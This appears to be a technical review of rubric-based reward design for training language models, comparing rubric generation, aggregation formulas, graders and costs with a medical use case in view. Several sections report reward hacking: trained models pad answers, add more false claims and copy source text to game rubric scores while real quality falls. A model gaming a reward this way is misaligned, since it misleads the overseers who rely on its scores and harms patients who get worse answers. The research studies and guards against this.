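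*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on about 1,900 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The reward was based on either an overall score or a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, graded the results on held-out prompts against human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval is a separate benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent.

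| Source of reward | General prompts, rubric score | Expert prompts, rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall score | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Rubrics written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |

Human-written rubrics did best on the held-out prompts, but model-written ones barely beat an overall score, so using a rubric doesn't by itself guarantee much improvement. The comparison is also imperfect because o3-mini gave the overall scores while GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. As the last column shows, training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after an adjustment for answer length.

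### How *Rubrics as Rewards* generates criteria

Few teams can write thousands of rubrics by hand. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for their 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini write them for a similar number of science prompts. The model received a question and its reference answer, and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a reader outside the field could check without looking anything up. It placed each criterion in one of four categories:

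- *Essential* criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- *Important* criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- *Optional* criteria cover style and extra depth.
- *Pitfalls* cover mistakes and omissions that are common for that question.

The medical rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum, and 13% of the criteria were pitfalls.

One of these rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its essential criteria require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion requires the answer to explain that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, to avoid the complications of overcorrection. A pitfall deducts a point if the answer doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection, so an answer can lose marks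 twice for the same omission.

Gunjal and colleagues combined the criteria in two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, the grader judges each criterion separately and a script calculates the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the answer alongside the whole rubric and gives one mark from one to ten. Implicit aggregation scored best overall and doesn't require the team to choose numerical weights. Explicit aggregation is easier for a doctor to audit because it shows where an answer gained or lost marks.

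Implicit aggregation improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms compared with a plain mark from one to ten. It also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers. Grading with four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than grading with criteria written for each question.

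Rubrics helped the weakest grader most. When Qwen-7B-Instruct did the grading, the trained model scored 22.0% with plain marks and 26.7% with rubrics. The corresponding scores were 24.9% and 25.0% with Qwen-14B-Instruct, and 25.3% and 27.9% with gpt-4o-mini. A team that can only use a small grader has a good reason to write rubrics, although the uneven gains suggest a fair amount of noise.

A pitfall's weight should be negative if it is worded as a fault and positive if it is worded as good behaviour. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer to word pitfalls as faults, such as failing to mention a risk, and to give them negative weights. In their explicit aggregation, however, they give pitfalls positive weights and assume that each describes good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. Their published examples include both kinds of wording with negative weights. A script that gives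 every pitfall the same sign would reward some faults or penalise some good answers, so a team should choose one convention and check every rubric against it.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets out a formula that handles both desirable and undesirable content:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

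Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, and the grader marks one of the small model's answers as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that most adults can take the two together | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Gives the maximum daily dose of both | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Advises taking ibuprofen with food | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Recommends a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol | −4 | Not met | 4 |

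The absolute values of the weights add up to 14, so the reward is 11/14, or 0.79. If the grader wrongly credits the answer with including the maximum doses, the reward rises to 14/14, or 1.0, which is a perfect score for an incomplete answer.

Rezaei et al. and *DR Tulu* instead add up the weights of all the criteria met, including the negative ones, and divide by the total of the positive weights, as HealthBench does. The painkiller answer then gets 7/10, and would get 3/10 if it recommended the cold remedy. The two formulas can give very different scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one version of the trained model scored 0.314 on HealthBench with the benchmark's own formula and 0.545 when avoided penalties earned points.

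In standard GRPO, both formulas give exactly the same advantages, because for any one prompt each formula only shifts and scales the other's rewards. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in *Olmo 3*, the formula that credits avoided penalties gives smaller advantages on prompts with heavy penalties. Scores from the two formulas should never be compared with each other.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

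*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) tested what happens when training optimizes heavily for rubric rewards. The prompts came from public collections of medical and scientific questions, and the rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. The medical data contained 12,519 training prompts and 1,391 test prompts, and the science data contained 19,806 and 2,201. Every criterion had a positive weight, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met.

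The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes through the prompts, with 16 outputs per prompt. In both medicine and science, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B. Each run took about a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Extra runs repeated the medical training on 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

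Every 25 training steps, the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

They also tested the rubrics themselves. They had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical model that GPT-OSS-120B had graded. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubrics and the untrained model when it didn't.

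Without the rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better training grader reduced the drop in overall ratings but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating, given by GPT-5.4 alone, fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

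The paper attributes the decline to what the rubrics reward. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by type, and those that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that weight was for specific factual statements, and the rest was for lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, ramble or sound too certain.

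The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. The weighted share of presence criteria that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to contain more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false barely changed, so the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

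This evidence is correlational. None of the runs trained on a rebalanced rubric, so the imbalance may not have caused the decline. The instructions for judging without a rubric also somewhat favoured short answers, because they told the models to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The judges were also models, and doctors might not have disliked the longer answers as much.

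On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's own rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content, but the model had not trained on them. So the smaller fall doesn't show that training on balanced rubrics would have solved the problem. Even so, when a reward gives no weight to concision, the model can become less concise without losing reward.

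### Penalties, compound criteria and essential requirements

Including penalties is the simplest precaution, but a model may not be good at guessing which ones a rubric needs. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the penalties (which they call "pitfalls") from their generated rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score was 37.2%, the same as with them. They suggest that a model struggles to predict the mistakes another model will make. The medical team could instead have a doctor read some outputs from an early training run and write penalties for the faults that appear.

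A penalty must be larger than the number of points a model can gain by including the fault. Suppose the small model learns to write a long answer that meets all three desirable criteria in the painkiller rubric but also recommends the cold remedy. With a penalty of −4, this answer scores 10/14, or 0.71, which is less than the 0.79 for the shorter, safer answer. With a penalty of −2, the long answer would score 10/12, or 0.83, and the safer one 9/12, or 0.75, so training would favour the dangerous recommendation.

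A separate rule can limit length. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, gave no reward to outputs that exceeded a limit set for the task, became repetitive or mixed languages. These rules need no judgement from the grader. A length limit doesn't prevent padding below it, so the rubric should still penalise irrelevant material.

**Compound criteria.** Each criterion should test one thing. The requirement to give the maximum dose of both painkillers contains two facts, and a grader may give full credit to an answer that has only one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that in more than a third of wrongly credited criteria, the output met only part of the requirement. If the criterion is split into two worth 1.5 points each, an answer with only one correct dose earns 12.5/14, or 0.89.

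The grader's general instructions can also change what a criterion requires. Under the grading prompt in the same paper, an answer need not contain every example that a criterion introduces with words such as "including". That rule is sensible for optional examples but dangerous for a list of symptoms that each require an ambulance. If every item matters, the criterion should explicitly require all of them, or the team should give each item its own criterion.

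Rezaei and colleagues required their human writers to make criteria objective, self-contained, free of overlap and limited to one point each. Stating the expected value helps with most of these. A grader can check "gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 4 grams" more reliably than "gives the correct dose", because the second depends on the grader's own knowledge.

**Essential requirements.** In a weighted sum, meeting minor criteria can make up for a serious failure. An answer that wrongly says not to take the two painkillers together, but meets every other criterion, still scores 9/14, or 0.64. Yu and colleagues prevent this by setting the reward to zero if the output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise the output keeps its weighted score.

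They tested their method on questions about images with the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, it beat a reward based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the zero rule helped. If every output in a GRPO group fails an essential criterion, the rule gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A good answer also gets zero if the grader wrongly marks one essential criterion as failed. The medical team should therefore call a criterion essential only if missing it would make the answer unsafe or useless.

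Some criteria don't need the grader's judgement. For a dose, date or phone number, Yu and colleagues had the grader copy the value from the output and a program compare it with the right one. They hid the right value from the grader so that it could not copy that instead. In their tests, revealing it raised the false positive rate on outputs with no final answer from 11.5% to 15.7%.

### Where expert time helps most

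A few hundred hours of doctors' time is not enough to write 20,000 rubrics, so the team has to decide which parts of the work need a doctor. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics led to the highest score, 35.9%, when the model had reference answers, but only 32.0% when it did not. Physician-written rubrics led to 34.8%. Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics, which beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures. Access to good references may explain part of the difference.

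References also mattered more than the size of the model that wrote the rubrics. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics written without references led to a score of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 31.9% when the small Qwen-7B-Instruct did. The gap was larger between o3-mini's rubrics with references (35.9%) and without them (32.4%). Having doctors write or correct reference answers for the most dangerous questions is therefore likely to help more than upgrading the model that writes the rubrics.

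Where no reference exists, documents can supply some of the missing knowledge. *DR Tulu* compared rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote from memory with rubrics it wrote after a web search. The model being trained started with a HealthBench score of 37.5. After 500 training steps, it scored 34.8 with the rubrics from memory and 37.9 with the search-based ones. The training questions concerned scientific literature rather than patients, so the result is weak evidence of how much a medical model would gain. But it shows that plausible rubrics can make a model worse at medical questions.

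Sharing criteria across prompts would save even more time, but the evidence for it is weak. Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed list of general requirements to their human-written rubrics. Scores fell from 61.0 to 59.4 on general prompts and rose only from 39.2 to 39.7 on expert prompts. A doctor could still write one precise penalty, such as one for recommending two products with the same active ingredient, and apply it to every question about over-the-counter medicines.

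Doctors don't need to spend much time setting exact weights for the criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels showing the grader how important each criterion was, the trained model's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the range of criteria seems to matter more than their weights.

Comparing pairs of answers can help a doctor who has priorities but can't express them as numbers. In the painkiller rubric, an answer that only says the combination is safe earns 5 points from the desirable criteria, the same as an answer that gives only the doses and the advice about food. If the doctor prefers the first answer, its criterion must be worth more than the other two together. Each choice narrows the possible weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this procedure with one to eight comparisons from each of 80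 people. Sometimes no set of weights fitted all of a person's choices, a sign that a weighted sum could not represent their judgement. Weights that do fit still need to be checked against new expert judgements.

### Revising rubrics during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. If all eight outputs in a GRPO group meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the advantages. In three training runs, *RARE* (2026) found that all eight outputs received full credit on more and more of the original criteria. The model can also develop new faults that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

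Rezaei and colleagues add criteria at every training step. For each prompt, they take eight pairs of outputs, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. A separate model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric does not yet cover and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, they add about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and the grader scores the outputs against the enlarged rubric.

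They give a mathematical reason for doing this. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The difference between the training update that the rubric gives and the ideal one then has an upper limit:

size of the error in the update ≤ typical size of the model's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

The gradient here measures how much an output's probability changes when the model's parameters change. Adding the right criteria lowers the limit. But this argument depends on the grader applying every criterion correctly and on the new criteria belonging to the true list, and neither is certain when a model writes the criteria.

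When the earlier version came from the previous training step, the added criteria raised the score on general prompts from 61.0 to 63.2 and on expert prompts from 39.2 to 41.5. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after adjusting for length. Criteria that o3-mini drew from single outputs of the starting model, without comparing outputs, produced most of the gain on the held-out prompts (62.9 on general and 40.9 on expert prompts) but did worse on GPQA-Diamond and AlpacaEval.

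At each training step in *DR Tulu*, GPT-4.1 reads all the outputs to a prompt and writes criteria that reward newly discovered strengths and penalize faults that several outputs share. One such fault was copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system then discards added criteria on which every output scores the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which scores vary most. Without the added criteria, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. A run that used Qwen3-8B to write the rubrics and grade the outputs averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for a run that used OpenAI models for the same number of steps.

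Choosing criteria by how much their scores vary may keep a vague criterion and drop a clear one, because a grader that applies the vague criterion almost at random will also produce varied scores. And if the system drops a safety criterion because every output meets it, the grader will no longer check whether later outputs still do. *DR Tulu* reduces this risk by keeping its initial criteria throughout training. The medical team should do the same with any criterion essential to safety.

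Ding, Huang and colleagues (*EvoRubrics*, 2026) trained the rubric writer alongside the model. They rewarded the writer for criteria that separate good outputs from bad ones, cover different qualities, resemble physicians' rubrics and help the model improve its answers. They compared this method with others on 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases. The scores below are average points per case.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
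|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| Imitation of another model's answers | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| Imitation, then physicians' fixed rubrics | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| Imitation, then the method of Rezaei and colleagues | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| Imitation, then a rubric writer trained alongside | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Adding criteria during training is not reliably better than using fixed rubrics. The method of Rezaei and colleagues roughly matched the fixed rubrics with the larger model and did far worse with the smaller one. Each figure comes from a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the training and the test, which may inflate the scores of all the trained models. Part of the new method's gain also did not come from revision, since the 4-billion-parameter model still did better with the rubric writer frozen at its starting point than with the physicians' fixed rubrics.

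Ding and colleagues also tried the method without physicians' rubrics as a guide. The smaller model still reached 18.9 on HealthBench, but on a different set of medical questions it scored 11.3, down from 15.1 before any training. Training with rubrics written without that guide can apparently raise a model's score on one test while lowering it on another.

*RARE* provides a cleaner test of revising a rubric, although it covers writing video scripts rather than medicine. At three points in training, it split a run into two branches that started from the same model and saw the same data in the same order. One branch kept the original rubric and the other used a revised one. After 20 more steps, the branch with the revised rubric wrote better scripts in all three cases, according to measures that stayed the same throughout.

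*MetaRubric* (2026) changed only 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training and 29.8% of those for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Its results suggest that the order of the changes matters, so using the final rubric from the start may not work as well. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), criteria became more specific during training. Across 100 prompts, the share that were little more than labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share with a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. A careful writer can make criteria more specific before training begins.

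Changing the rubric makes the reward harder to interpret, since a lower reward may mean that the model got worse or that the criteria got stricter. *HarnessRL* (2026) distinguishes these cases by scoring the same stored outputs with both the current rubric and the proposed one. Old versions of the rubric are also worth keeping because removed criteria may be needed again. In the paper's log for a single prompt, the system restored two chemistry criteria late in the run after earlier revisions had removed them.

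*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops when the rubric and the model change together, and of criteria that drift from their original purpose. The medical team could limit both by revising the rubric only at planned intervals and having a doctor approve each deletion and new penalty. It should also keep a separate set of questions that it never trains on and whose rubrics never change.

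## Choosing the grading model by accuracy, cost and permission

Models differ widely in how well they apply a rubric, but the most accurate one isn't always the right choice. The medical team also has to pay for tens of thousands of grades and check that the grader's provider allows the grades to be used in training.

### How candidate graders compare

Before training anything, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared seven candidate graders on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table shows how often each candidate agreed with the reference panel's majority verdict on a criterion, and breaks down its errors by type.

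| Grader | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science | Wrongly accepts, medicine | Wrongly accepts, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
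| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each field add up to 100%, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them rates. GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% in medicine is its wrong acceptances divided by all criteria, including those the answers met. Its false positive rate, which divides by unmet criteria only, must be higher.

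Size is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger, and did far better than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also larger. Graders with similar agreement can make different errors. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did but wrongly accepted about 50% more criteria, so GPT-OSS-20B is safer if the team mainly wants to avoid rewarding false statements. Accuracy can vary by field. GPT-5-nano scored almost five points lower in science than in medicine, so a general ranking cannot replace a test on the team's own questions.

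All but one of the candidates come from OpenAI, as does one of the three panel models, so agreement with the panel may slightly overstate the OpenAI candidates' accuracy. The gaps between graders are also larger when measured against the panel than against experts. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B led GPT-4o-mini by nine points in agreement with the panel, but by only four points of macro-F1 against medical experts.

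A more accurate grader helps most where the weaker one makes many mistakes. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and had GPT-5.4 mark the results. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader raised the best medical score from about 35.5 to 36.7, and the best science score from 36.3 to 39.2. The gain was larger in science, where GPT-4o-mini agreed least with the panel.

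### Training with different graders

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed only the grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the medical prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The grader gave each answer one overall mark based on the whole rubric. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight outputs for each of eight prompts per step. GPT-4o-mini then marked the finished models on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different developer, marked most of the same answers again.

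| Training grader | Score, marked by GPT-4o-mini | Score, marked by GLM-5.3-Flash | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | – | 1,610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 4,742 |
| GPT-4o | 0.335 | 0.285 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 |

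Using a different grader changed the score by up to 0.043, slightly more than the gain from training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the paper reports repeated runs only for science.

The ranking also depends on which model marks the test. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 tied when GPT-4o-mini was the marker, but DeepSeek-V3.1 led by more than two points when GLM-5.3-Flash was. The two models trained on grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost the most under the independent marker. The choice of marker probably also explains part of GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-120B, since the accuracy table has them in the opposite order. The short training runs may explain some of the rest, because in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades improved until step 200 before declining.

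The graders' ranking was different again in science. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as grader scored lowest of the five on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.345 against 0.406 for the best. But it overtook two of the others when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the answer options in ten different orders, so small differences between graders on this test mean little.

Training made answers much longer under every grader for which the paper reports lengths. The table understates the growth because its lengths come from 1,000 prompts with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. The trained model scored 0.208 on this set, below the untrained model's 0.266, probably because the cap cut off so many answers.

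A penalty for length fixed most of this without lowering quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the penalty cut the mean length from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, shortened answers to 1,629 characters and left the score almost unchanged at 0.295. LoRA also needs less computing power, which is another reason for a small team to try it.

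An overall score can also hide a dangerous decline. On 132 HealthBench cases that were clearly emergencies, every trained model in the study scored below the untrained one, regardless of which grader was used in training. The medical team should compare graders separately on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Using two graders together

No single grader was best on every theme. For example, training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the grader produced the better model for emergency referrals and for asking patients for missing information, while GPT-4o-mini produced the better one for expressing uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the marks of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, but the resulting model scored 0.307, between the scores of the models trained with each grader alone.

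Averaging scores fails when graders disagree sharply. One rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, but the answer argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. The average, about 3.5, reflects neither score, and in a group of weak answers it would be high enough for training to reinforce the answer despite its violation of the rubric.

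Liu and colleagues changed the calculation in two ways. They first weighted each grader by its confidence. The probabilities that a grader assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 give an expected rating and a variance, a measure of their spread. The weight is

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)

Suppose one grader splits its probability equally between 2 and 4. Its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. A second grader puts all its probability on 4, so its confidence is 1. The weighted rating is (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 1.5, or about 3.7, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. Dividing the weighted rating by five gives a reward of 0.73.

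The other change removes outputs on which the graders disagree. In medicine, if the graders' scores differed by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the output received the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage was zero and it had no effect on the update.

| Graders | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 |
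| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The full method beat every single grader, and it stayed ahead under GLM-5.3-Flash, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. But the results are erratic. Dropping disagreements helped one pair of graders and apparently hurt the other unless combined with confidence weighting. With the second pair and confidence weighting, lowering the disagreement limit from 1.2 points to 1.0 cut the validation score from 0.365 to 0.235, which was worse than with no limit. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that luck plays a considerable part. In science, the method's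 lead over the best single grader was not statistically significant across five runs.

The graders differed mostly in strictness. In four more runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek model, the limit excluded about a quarter of 25,600 outputs, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than DeepSeek had. Excluding them therefore discards many cases where the stricter grader may have caught a real fault, and Liu and colleagues warn that these could include safety problems. For safety criteria, the medical team would do better to use the stricter rating or ask a doctor.

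### What the grades cost

The price of a run depends first on the number of grades. A team that trains for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 outputs per prompt, needs 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 grades. Liu and colleagues published their bills for 6,400 grades, one twelfth of that number.

| Grader | 6,400 grades | 76,800 grades at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.99 | $12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $3.47 | $42 |
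| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | $4.46 | $54 |
| GPT-4o | $18.42 | $221 |

GPT-4o cost almost nineteen times as much as GPT-4o-mini and did not produce a better model under either marker. These are older models, and newer ones may be priced quite differently, so the team should grade a hundred outputs and use the bill to estimate the full cost before committing to a run.

The bills are also low because each grader returned only a rating. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and usually charge more per token for those it writes. Suppose a written token costs five times as much as a read one, and the question, rubric and answer total 1,500 tokens. A grade then costs as much as 1,550 read tokens if the grader writes 10 tokens, and as much as 6,500 if it writes a 1,000-token explanation, about four times as much. At the price of the GPT-4o judgements in *ThReadMed-QA*, two thirds of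 a cent each, 76,800 grades would cost about $500.

Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria, and it may gain little. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared this approach with grading all the criteria in one call on medical answers, and agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. The team can therefore ask for all the verdicts on an answer in one call and still see the verdict for each criterion.

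Published experiments often use far more grades than this example. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* graded 16 outputs per prompt in each of five passes, or 80 calls per prompt, for a total of about 1.0 million calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science.

**Comparing pairs.** Grading by comparison costs several times more than grading each output separately. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues describe two ways to score a group of n outputs. Comparing every output with every other, in both orders, takes n(n − 1) comparisons. Comparing each output with one chosen at random from the group, also in both orders, takes 2(n − 1). A group of eight therefore needs 56 or 14 comparisons, instead of 8 separate grades. Over the whole run, the team would pay for 537,600 or 134,400 comparisons, each longer than a single grade because the grader reads two answers.

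Whitehouse and colleagues found that more comparisons improved results on hard general requests, but the benefit mostly levelled off elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage from comparisons in medicine. On the set of 1,000 prompts, comparisons produced a slightly better model than single marks with GPT-4o-mini as the grader (0.312 against 0.296), a slightly worse one with DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.306 against 0.317) and a much worse one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.172 against 0.310).

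**Running the grader in-house.** A team that runs its own grader pays for hardware instead of API calls. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. Speed is a bigger problem for a grader that reasons before scoring, though such a grader may be harder to exploit. If it writes 2,000 tokens per grade, the 76,800 grades require about 154 million tokens, compared with less than a million for a grader that returns only a rating.

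Large laboratories handle this by adding machines. Whitehouse and colleagues used 64 H200 chips to train a model of only 1.7 billion parameters with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning grader. Sixteen of the chips ran models, and the other 48 did the training. With a single eight-chip server, the medical team would have to choose a smaller grader, accept much slower training or pay a provider.

**Training without a grader.** *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* removes the grader from training altogether. It relies on the fact that a model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 45 percentage points more of the medical rubrics by weight. The method works as follows:

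1. The model writes one answer to a prompt without seeing the rubric.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the prompt, the rubric and that answer. At each position in the answer, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. The training software moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

Across four models and two tests in each field, the new method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench alone, however, GRPO did better for three of the four models. The new method's one clear advantage in medicine was a lower rate of false claims than GRPO. By the end of training, a model-based check rated 35.1% of the claims in its answers as false and 45.1% of those in GRPO's, both up from 30.5% before training. The new method can only teach what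 the original model already does when it sees the rubric, so a model that lacks the medical knowledge will not gain it this way.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a strong grader

A cheap grader could mark every output and pass only the cases it is uncertain about to a stronger, more expensive one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. The cheap grader was a fast reward model, built by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,800 pairs of answers that people had compared. The expensive grader was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it decides.

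The method depends on which kind of uncertainty triggers the use of a stronger grader. The reward model may be uncertain because two answers are almost equally good, in which case a stronger grader helps little, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data, in which case a stronger grader may be more accurate. Xu and colleagues measured the second kind by how far a pair lay from the training examples, and sent every pair above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1.

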